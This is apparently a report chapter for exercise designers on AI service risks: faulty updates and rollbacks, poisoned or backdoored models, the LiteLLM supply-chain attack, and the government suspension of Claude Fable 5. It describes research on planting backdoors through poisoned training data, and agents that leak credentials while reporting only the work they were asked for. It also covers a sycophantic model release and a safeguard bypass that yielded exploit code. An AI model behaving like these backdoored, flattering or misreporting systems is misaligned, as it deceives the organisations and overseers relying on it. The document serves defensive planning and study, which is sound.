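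The new version scored about 3 points lower than the old one on a mental health test. OpenAI gives a standard error, a measure of random variation, of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version's standard error was similar, the fall is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, which would rarely happen by chance. The update may still be an improvement for someone who wants a quick answer. Paying customers kept their main model, but the change also affected those who used up their message allowance, because they were switched to Luna.

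The loss of earlier reasoning and the instruction to shorten answers in Claude Code, described in the previous section, also came from faulty updates. InfoQ adds that many Anthropic employees were using different builds from the ones customers had, so their daily use was a poor test. The instruction caused problems in combination with other changes to the prompt, much as the separate changes to GPT-4o had. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to these instructions on each model, and to introduce changes that might make the model less capable gradually so it has time to watch for problems.

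However, gradual releases can make a fault harder to identify. The Claude Code changes reached different users on different schedules, so the complaints suggested a general, inconsistent decline. A provider running several staged releases at once could face the same problem.

### Where the CrowdStrike comparison breaks down

A supplier that sends 1% of its customers a file that crashes their computers will probably hear about it within minutes. A faulty model update is harder to notice because the model keeps giving fluent answers. Suppose the provider learns of the problem only from complaints and starts investigating after the thousandth. If only 5% of users have the update, complaints arrive at one-twentieth of the rate, so about as many people get bad answers before the investigation starts as in a full release. The small stage still means that far fewer people get bad answers while engineers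 investigate and roll back. But if each stage lasts a fixed three days, the provider may widen the release before the thousandth complaint arrives.

A rented model is easier to repair than a crashed computer. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o from its own servers in about a day, without sending a technician to anyone's desk. Correcting the decisions that the faulty version influenced is harder, and restoring the old version does not do it. A computer that would not start left no such decisions to correct, but a model that was too agreeable for five days may have influenced thousands of lending decisions.

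A rollback can also cause problems for customers who have adapted to the new version. Their prompts often compensate for one version's habits, and their automatic checks are built for answers of a certain length and form. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* that Luna's average answer on one health test grew from 2,920 to 5,289 characters when GPT-6 replaced GPT-5.6 in October. Software that cut off answers at 4,000 characters would have worked well with the old model but lost the end of many answers from the new one. A customer who then rewrote its prompts to get shorter answers might find the old model too brief after a rollback.

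This retuning takes time even for a model's maker. Anthropic began adapting Claude Code a few weeks before it released the model Opus 4.7, because each model behaves a little differently. The harmful instruction to shorten answers was part of that work. A hospital that hears of a new version on the day of release doesn't have those weeks to prepare, and it probably has fewer people who know how to write the prompts.

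### Version pinning and retirement

Version pinning means staying on one fixed version of a model until the customer chooses to change. Providers give versions separate names, often with a date, so that a customer's software can request the one it has already tested. A more general name may point to whatever version is newest. Pinning lets the customer run an acceptance test before switching. One method is a shadow run, in which the new version receives copies of real requests and staff compare its answers with the current model's, but only the current model's answers are used. The customer pays for both versions during the test.

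People who use a model through a chat application usually can't pin it in this way. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT without changing its name. According to *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026), the update did not affect the API, which businesses' software uses to call the model. A firm could therefore have tested GPT-5.6 Sol in its own software while its staff used a different version in ChatGPT under the same name.

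A bank's acceptance test should include questions that invite the wrong answer. A sycophantic model may correctly answer an ordinary test question about whether a borrower meets the lending rules, but it might fail if the question began with the manager's opinion that the borrower obviously qualifies. Testers should ask both versions and count how often the answer changes.

Customers who pin a model version also miss improvements. According to Infobae, Luna's 29 October version made more factual errors than the previous version, from 7 October, but fewer than the August model it had replaced, so returning to the August model would have increased errors.

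Customers can pin a model version only until the provider retires it. Keeping an old model available requires the provider to reserve expensive chips and maintain the surrounding software, which is harder to justify as customers leave. Once the provider switches the model off, requests for it by name either fail or go to a successor. Customers who have downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can keep running it, but customers of a closed model have no copy to run.

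Retiring an old model version can also undo some of the protection that pinning gives a sector. If fifty hospitals each choose when to switch to a new version, the first to switch can warn the others about faults. A retirement date pushes the hospitals that have waited into switching during the same few weeks, when the provider's support staff are busiest and the old version will soon be unavailable.

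### More frequent updates

Suppliers will probably have to change their software more often, because AI models have become good at finding security weaknesses that defenders must repair before attackers use them. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). In all three of the Bank's scenarios for how AI might change cyber risk, financial firms would have to install security fixes faster and more often, with more errors and a greater risk of disruption. Some fixes cause outages even in the best scenario, and in the worst, firms may have to act in an emergency before anyone has tested the fixes properly.

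The Bank's argument is about security fixes to software in general, not new model versions, but it also applies to the programs that connect a bank to its model and to the servers that run the model. Suppose that one update in a thousand causes a serious failure. A supplier that issues 12 updates a year has about a 1.2% chance of at least one such failure in a given year, and a supplier that issues 240 has about a 21% chance. This assumes that the risk per update stays the same as updates become more frequent, but it could fall if each update is smaller or rise if updates are rushed.

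Security fixes also create pressure to shorten or skip staged release. Trying a fix on a small group for a week protects everyone else if the fix is faulty, but leaves them exposed to the weakness it repairs. CrowdStrike sent out its data files quickly for a similar reason.

### Severity settings

An exercise designer has to decide how many users get the update before anyone detects the fault. Multiplying the share of users affected by the number of days gives a simple measure of exposure. If the GPT-4o release and rollback each progressed evenly over a day, with about three days between them, the exposure was equivalent to all users having the faulty version for four days. A sector that makes 2 million decisions a day with a model would make 160,000 extra errors in that time if the fault added two errors per hundred decisions. If the provider had caught the fault after three days at 5% of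 users, and then taken a day to roll back, the total would have been about 7,000.

A scenario designer should count the hours to rollback from the provider's decision to act, and set the time to discovery separately. Based on the GPT-4o rollback, about 24 hours is reasonable for a provider that still has the old version running somewhere and wants to restore it carefully. The designer can also add a quick partial fix, such as OpenAI's change to the system prompt, so that participants must decide whether a somewhat better model is good enough to use again.

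The exercise probably changes most depending on whether the old version is still available. If it is, participants can switch to manual work for a day or two and then start checking past decisions. If the provider retired it the month before, they must rewrite prompts for the faulty version, wait for a repaired one, or move to another company's model that they may never have tested. The designer can also keep the old version available but specify that half the firms have already adapted their prompts to the new one. A rollback then helps the firms that changed nothing but disrupts the ones that reacted fastest.

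## Compromised or poisoned models

A compromised model contains a fault that somebody put there on purpose and probably tried to hide, unlike a faulty update, which is a mistake the provider wants to correct. The fault is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a topic. Without the trigger the model works normally, so customers may use it for months before anything goes wrong.

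### Three ways in

Attackers can corrupt the data a model learns from, alter the finished model's files, or tamper with the software around the model.

Corrupting training data requires the least access. Models learn mostly from text on the public web, which anybody can add to, and providers also get examples from contractors, whose staff could include an attacker. Every customer of the resulting model is exposed. If the provider kept a complete copy of the training data, the evidence is still there, but it may be only a few hundred documents among many millions.

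To alter a model's files, an attacker must either publish the model or break into the place where someone else stores it. The victims are organisations that download the files and anyone who buys a product containing them. According to AI News, firms reuse models from public repositories because training is expensive, so one tampered model can reach many firms. Tampering is easy to prove by comparing the altered copy with a trusted original, but if the publisher did the tampering, there may be no clean original.

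The software around a model carries its requests, stores the passwords it needs and runs its tools. An attacker who takes over the release account for one of these software projects, or a tool the project relies on, can send malicious code to everyone who installs the next version. The model is unchanged, but the attacker may be able to read what customers send it. This kind of attack usually leaves the best evidence, because installation logs and network records show who had the bad version and when.

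### The 250-document study

In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies AI risks), the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published the largest experiment on poisoned training data up to then, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They trained larger models on more text, as is normal, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They ran each combination three times.

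The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data.

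The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned existing models, that is, trained them further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results are weak evidence about the models that banks and hospitals rent. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and a user would notice it. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safeguards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further clean training slowly weakened the effect. The leading commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights. The researchers put the documents straight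 into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a provider's selection and filtering. Anthropic thinks getting documents into the training data is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents required.

### What later experiments added

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text that outsiders add to web pages would reach a training set. The researchers found somewhere to add text on 3.4% of sampled pages. Software that extracts the text of a page would keep 71.9% of the additions, and 5.5% of those would pass the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, or one attempt in 750. The researchers simulated the additions and used one openly published set of filters, so the figure could be quite different for a commercial provider.

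Researchers trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the highest dose of this text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after the model was trained to follow instructions. In the smallest model, the preference rose by 18.6 points, and 7.4 remained after the same training.

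*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for a harmful action planted in an agent. The action survived clean later training and became more frequent as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights, although with 2,500 poisoned documents it appeared on only 1.4% of test prompts. Later training therefore removes some planted behaviours and leaves others, and nobody has shown which pattern holds for models of commercial size.

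*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) replicated the fine-tuning result for agents. Across 161 training runs, whether an agent learned the backdoor again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. When triggered, the agents leaked users' credentials but reported only the work the users had asked for.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a free software package that lets a program send requests to many providers' models through one interface. A firm may install it to avoid depending on a single provider, but the firm then depends on LiteLLM. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public library of packages for the Python programming language. The next day, Schaumann (2026) warned a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* that the code stole credentials and installed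 a backdoor, a hidden way back into the computer.

The following times, in UTC, combine the accounts of LiteLLM's maintainers, the company that found the attack (FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026)) and the security firm Integrity360:

- 10:39: the attackers published version 1.82.7.
- 10:52: they published version 1.82.8, which could run without anyone starting LiteLLM.
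- 11:48: FutureSearch discovered the attack.
- 12:30: FutureSearch warned that 1.82.7 was malicious too.
- 12:44: the attackers began flooding the public report with automated comments. They also used stolen maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned".
- 13:38: PyPI blocked all downloads of LiteLLM.
- 15:27: the malicious versions were gone from PyPI.

The maintainers say the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, but that is hard to reconcile with the other times because that period would have ended before FutureSearch discovered the attack. Integrity360's times give almost three hours, and Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, wrote of "just a few hours". A firm checking its own logs should use the longer period.

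The malicious code was discovered by luck when, according to Integrity360, a flaw made it copy itself until a FutureSearch machine crashed. Without the flaw, it might have run unnoticed for much longer. Customers who checked the project's own page for confirmation would have found a closed report that the software's maintainers appeared to have dismissed. Exercise organisers could use the closed report as an inject.

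*LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, says the maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software. It also says that customers running LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation, were unaffected because the image pins the version of each component. The number of victims is harder to establish because download counts include automated systems that fetch a package many times, and miss people who received it inside another product. FutureSearch said that none of its own users were affected.

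### Signed files and their limits

A digital signature lets a customer check that a model's files have not changed since the publisher signed them. The publisher calculates a short code for each file, called a hash, that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The customer recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. NVIDIA signs each version of its models this way, treating the weights, settings and tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) as one unit.

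Signing protects a model from tampering between its publisher and its user. It does not protect against poisoned training data, because the publisher then signs the poisoned model and the signature is valid. A stolen release account may cause the same problem if it gives access to the signing key. A provenance record, which lists where a model and its data came from, would help investigators trace the poisoning. When OpenSSF announced a model-signing format, it described adding training data sources as future work. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes signing every stage from training data to individual answers, and says that no production system yet signs answers this way. A hospital that rents a model over the internet never receives the files, so it cannot check their signature.

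Signatures are more useful after an attack. Once investigators know the hash of a bad file, every organisation can search its computers for copies. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes automating much of this work.

### Searching for a hidden trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner that checks open-weight models for planted behaviour. According to The Hacker News (2026), it gets a model to reproduce fragments of text memorised in training, then ranks them by how much they look like triggers. In the results summarised by *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies more, it recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

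Thirteen clean models are too few to establish the scanner's false alarm rate, which could be as high as 20%. If the rate were 2% and 5 of the 1,000 models in a repository were poisoned, the scanner would flag about 4 of the poisoned models and 20 clean ones, so fewer than one in five flagged models would be poisoned. A clean result would lower the chance that a model is poisoned from 0.5% to about 0.06%, but only for backdoors like the ones in the test.

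Other backdoors are much harder to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter, with no fixed phrase. The researchers generated 512 texts from the model, as Microsoft's method would, and only one was related to the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that examines the weights without running the model. The scan identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, but in none of the 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for it.

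The Hacker News reports that Microsoft's scanner does not work on proprietary models. A bank that rents such a model must either rely on the provider to look for backdoors or run its own tests of the model's behaviour. Standard behavioural tests do little to reveal a backdoor. The poisoned models in *PoisonForge* (2026), with 2 to 32 billion weights, scored within one percentage point of the originals on three common benchmarks. The trigger in *SilentCall* was a date, so a customer who tested the agent a year before it would have found nothing wrong.

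The rarer a poisoned model's trigger is in ordinary work, the more requests a tester needs to encounter it. If the trigger occurs in a fraction f of requests, a tester needs about 3/f random requests for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A trigger that occurs in one request out of 20,000 therefore requires about 60,000 requests, and somebody still has to notice the bad answer.

It may be easier to watch for the harm itself. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines an agent's actions before they run. In their test, it caught every malicious action and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. At that rate, a firm whose agents take 10,000 legitimate actions a day would get about 173 false alarms. The malicious actions were all the same, so the test shows little about how the monitor would handle a different attack. This approach also doesn't help when a model only gives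 advice, such as when it writes a biased summary of a loan application.

### Why a rollback may not be enough

A provider can usually fix a faulty update by returning to an earlier version, but after an attack that version may have the same backdoor. If the poison entered early in training, every version built on that model may have inherited it, and Graf and colleagues warn that removing it may require training again from scratch. Repairs short of full retraining sometimes work in experiments. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a later round of clean training deactivated a planted backdoor, and *BackFlush* (2026) reports a removal method that cut the trigger's success rate from 95–99% to under 1%. A bank would still need some assurance that no other backdoor remained.

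LiteLLM's problem was simpler because its earlier versions could be compared line by line. The maintainers checked the last 20 versions and found no signs of tampering, and an outside company reviewed their work. But removing the package did not make stolen passwords safe, so firms that had installed it had to replace each one.

Customers must also review what the model did before the compromise was discovered. If investigators have identified the trigger, staff can search old requests for it. If they haven't, staff may have to sample past outputs at random, which is as unlikely to find the problem as testing is. A firm that deletes its logs after 30 days can't use either method to check older work. Wiping and reinstalling a system too quickly can also destroy the evidence needed to find the trigger.

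The hardest decision is whether to stop using a model on suspicion alone. Let p be the probability that it is compromised, H the expected harm per day of continuing if it is, and S the daily cost of stopping. Stopping is cheaper when

p × H > S

If it costs a bank £50,000 a day in extra staff and delays to stop using a model, and a compromised model would cost it £2 million a day, the bank should stop once the probability that the model is compromised exceeds 2.5%, which is far short of proof. The bank may have only a rough idea of that probability and the potential loss, and in a hospital, stopping can itself harm patients. A partial stop may be better, for example letting the model draft payments while a person approves each one.

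### From first suspicion to recall

Suppose 40 hospitals use the same model to check suppliers' invoices, 20,000 a day in total. Someone has planted a backdoor that makes the model approve inflated invoices from one supplier, which sends about one a day. The model has been in use for 200 days.

- Day 0: a clerk at one hospital questions an invoice that the model approved.
- Day 1: the hospital resubmits the invoice under a different supplier's name, and the model rejects it. Staff save the logs, tell the provider and return to manual checks.
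- Day 3: the provider reproduces the fault and finds it in the previous version too. It warns the other 39 hospitals, although it cannot yet rule out an innocent cause.
- Day 8: engineers find planted documents in the training data. The provider recalls every version trained on them, going back 11 months.
- Day 9: the hospitals search 4 million old invoices for the supplier's name and find about 200 to review.

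The first hospital stopped a week before there was proof, and the others had to make the same choice on day 3 based only on the provider's warning. The search on day 9 was quick because the clerk's suspicion had led to the trigger. Without knowing the trigger, the hospitals would have needed to check about 60,000 randomly chosen invoices for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad approval, which would take 5,000 hours at five minutes per invoice.

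### Severity settings

The tampering with LiteLLM was discovered within a few hours, but only because the malicious code crashed a computer. Researchers planted the model backdoors described above themselves, so those experiments don't show how long a real one would stay hidden. A scenario designer could reasonably assume that a compromise goes undetected for several months, and should then decide how many organisations still have logs from the start of that period.

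A broad trigger causes more bad decisions per day than a narrow one, but may be discovered sooner. In a sector that makes 2 million decisions a day, a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 decisions causes 20 bad ones a day, or 3,600 if nobody notices for six months. A trigger that occurs once in 1,000 causes 2,000 a day, but somebody might notice within three days, after 6,000 bad decisions. Although the totals are similar, an exercise with a broad trigger mostly gives participants practice in stopping quickly, while one with a narrow trigger tests whether anybody connects a few odd cases at different organisations. A narrow trigger can also do far more harm per case if the attacker aims it at large payments.

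Recovery time depends largely on whether a trusted copy exists. LiteLLM published a list of verified safe versions three days after the attack and a new clean release after six, according to its *Security Update* (2026). A provider with a poisoned base model might need months. Scenario designers can also make the copy's status uncertain by having the provider report that the previous version shows no signs of tampering so far. Some participants will switch back to it and others will refuse. Participants can avoid this decision by moving to another provider's model, unless both models are accessed through the same compromised software.

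## Sudden loss of access for legal, political or contractual reasons

A model can be in perfect working order and still be unavailable because somebody with the power to withdraw it has done so. That may be a government, a regulator, the provider or another company in the supply chain. Engineers cannot restore the service, and the people who can may be negotiating over something that has nothing to do with the customer. (A provider that runs out of money is a different case, covered in the next section.)

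### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received a US government order at 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, says that Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national access, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

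Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. Its other models kept working.

Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The model was still answering at 9:57pm Washington time. At 9:59pm the script got an error message saying that Fable 5 was not available and recommending Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had received the order 4 hours and 38 minutes earlier. Customers had less warning than that, because the company first had to decide what to do and announce it.

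Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that in its own tests, weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same code. Lutnick wrote of a broader concern, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

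It is harder to say how much damage the suspension did. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the British MP Al Carns, hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had lost access to Fable 5, but it names none of them. The research firm Gartner (2026) points out that the immediate impact was limited because the model had been live for only three days. Few hospitals could have built an essential service on it in that time. The most likely exceptions are organisations whose software automatically adopts a provider's latest model, a risk mentioned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). Customers that had pinned Opus 4.8 would not have been affected.

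The Next Web reports that customers who had been trying Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, and called the switch a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that businesses also turned to open-weight models from Canada's Cohere and China's Moonshot and Zhipu.

Access returned in steps:

- 14 June: more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.
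- 15 June: Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials in Washington to negotiate.
- 26 June: the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted US organisations. There were more than 100, a source told Reuters (*US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026)). Their foreign employees could use it too, but companies that were not on the list still needed a licence.
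- 30 June: Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, in a post that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes.
- 1 July: Fable 5 came back worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible.

About 18 days passed between Willison's error message and 1 July, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

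Fable 5 behaved differently when it returned, because Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead. A bank that had finished testing Fable 5 on 11 June would have needed to repeat some of those tests in July.

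### The law behind the order

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, and US law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. According to Reuters, Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. He did not publish a rule. The Commerce Department can privately notify a company that it now needs a licence by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department has often used such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale.

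The order's legal basis is open to question. Export control experts told Reuters that using a model remotely does not export it, and that the regulations do not control remote access. In a letter to the department, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), a member of Congress, could only state which regulation it understood the government to have used. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, so these doubts did not help customers in June.

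The government could do this again just as quickly. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a congressional committee that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global (2026)). A presidential order from June sets out a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler said AI companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution, and he presented those tools as the alternative for companies that don't take part.

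### Other ways to lose a working model

Sanctions can lead a supplier to cut off a customer even when they do not bind the supplier directly. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services. Nayara said it had received no notice and that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. It went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services after about a week. These were office tools, but a provider's lawyers could respond to sanctions in the same way by having it suspend access to an AI model.

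A regulator can restrict a model across a whole market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no notice period for customers. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, and if those talks became public, customers would probably get more warning than they did in June. No such order was publicly known by October 2026.

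Providers can also change which customers they accept. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. A subsidiary in Singapore could lose access to its model because of who owns its parent company. A long-standing customer could also lose access if such a firm bought a majority stake in it.

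Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department, its customer, use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Reuters reports, and in February 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk. The government allowed up to six months to phase the models out. Defence contractors that were not involved in the dispute also had to examine their own use of Claude.

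SpaceX bought Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies, in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control, and it gave the longest notice the contract provided for. It also withheld new models immediately. OpenAI said it was acting because other companies owned by Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had broken its terms.

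Cursor's users had no say in that contract. They could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor if they bought access from OpenAI themselves, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). EU law lets customers of cloud services switch supplier on two months' notice, but The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that this right doesn't protect customers whose provider withdraws. Nobody has yet ruled on whether renting a model counts as a cloud service.

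The cut-off never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that also covers its newer models (Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)). A team that spent the autumn moving its work to another model turned out not to need the move, but in October it would have been reckless to count on OpenAI changing its plan.

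A provider may also withdraw a model it considers unsafe. It needs nobody's permission and usually has good reason not to wait. OpenAI, for example, took about a day to remove the flattering version of GPT-4o. Anthropic now says it will immediately start putting preliminary defences in place once it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards). A customer might then find that the model refuses work it did an hour earlier.

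| Case | Who decided | Notice | Who was affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | One company | Services back after about a week |
| Chinese-owned companies, September 2025 | Anthropic | No transition period announced | Companies with majority owners in unsupported countries | No end date |
| Supply chain risk designation, February 2026 | US Defense Department | Up to six months | Federal agencies and defence contractors | Anthropic went to court |
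| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Under five hours | All users of both models | Controls withdrawn, Fable 5 back after about 18 days |
| Cursor, August 2026 | OpenAI | 76 days | Users of one programming tool | New agreement before any cut-off |

### A second provider under the same government

The usual advice is to have a second provider ready. Let q be the chance that a decision of this kind cuts off the main provider in a given year, and s the chance that the backup goes too, given that the main one has gone. The chance of losing both is

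q × s

Suppose a customer has a 2% chance each year of losing access to its main AI provider. If the backup provider has the same 2% chance and the two losses are independent, the customer loses both in the same year about once in 2,500 years. If both providers are subject to the same government, and the chance of losing the backup in a year when the main provider is lost is 30%, that becomes about once in 170 years. Nobody has the data to estimate either probability, but a customer can make losing both less likely by choosing a backup that is subject to a different government.

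In June 2026, another American model would have been a sufficient backup. The order named two models, and even Anthropic's Opus 4.8 stayed available. But on 26 June OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limiting it to a small group of vetted partners, Reuters reported. Nobody lost a model they were already using, but the government had restricted the newest models of two leading American providers within a fortnight. OpenAI is a good backup for a British hospital if the US government is in a dispute with Anthropic, but a poor one if the government decides that foreigners should not use powerful models.

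Access to an AI model can depend on decisions made outside the developer's home country. A French model running on an American company's cloud depends on decisions in both France and the United States, and a British software product that uses an American model depends on decisions in both Britain and the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to look for every tool that could send requests to a restricted model, including through vendors and automatic routing. A company that does this before a crisis can also record which governments could stop each supplier from providing its service.

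### Keeping a copy of an open-weight model

A customer that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after the developer withdraws it or relations between their countries break down. The model has to be on the customer's own computers, or on ones that an order cutting off access wouldn't affect. A government can still forbid its own banks or hospitals to use the model, which matters because two of the three developers that The New Stack mentions are Chinese.

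The hardware needed depends mainly on the number of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus memory for the text it is working on. A model with 30 billion weights fits on one such chip. The hardware must also handle peak demand. If a hospital group needs 3,000 summaries an hour of 600 tokens each, the model has to write 500 tokens a second.

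Finding out whether a replacement model's error rate is 2% or 4% takes about 95 hours of checking (see the section on silent degradation), and staff may also have to rewrite their prompts. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their promises to customers, limits on data handling and sector rules before rerouting work, even to another model from the same provider.

Somebody also has to install security fixes, keep the machines running and know how to restart the model at night. A large bank can employ people to do this, but a small hospital probably can't. Twenty hospitals could share one installation, although this would create a new common point of failure. They could save money by using the copy only for urgent work. During a suspension, a smaller model that summarises notes adequately is more useful than a larger one that nobody has tested.

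### Would national or European models help?

The Fable 5 suspension strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data centres and data under a country's own control. Nolan cites EU figures showing that foreign suppliers provide over 80% of the technology the bloc uses and 70% of its cloud services. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, argued that others can shut off any infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) says that European states must prioritise managing such dependencies. The Commission responded that measures like the suspension should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026), but Washington was not obliged to comply.

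The Commission had published a plan on 3 June, nine days before the order. The plan aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and estimates total investment at €422 billion over a decade, for chips, cloud services and software as well as AI. The Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Under the proposals, only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard, and the competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble". Electron Libre objects that Europe has plenty of strategies but too few technological results. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known AI developer, still lags behind the American companies.

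Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should try to match them. If the gap is only a few percentage points, she argues, closing it may not be worth the cost, and smaller models that need less computing power would serve Europe better. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wants the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. That would spread the cost, but the EU would have to rely on several governments to keep their promises.

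American customers lost Fable 5 on the same evening in June as everyone else, even though their provider was domestic. A domestic model protects a country from being cut off by foreign governments, but its own government can still withdraw it. A sector that moves to a single national provider is also more exposed if that provider fails for any other reason. However, American organisations on the approved list were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

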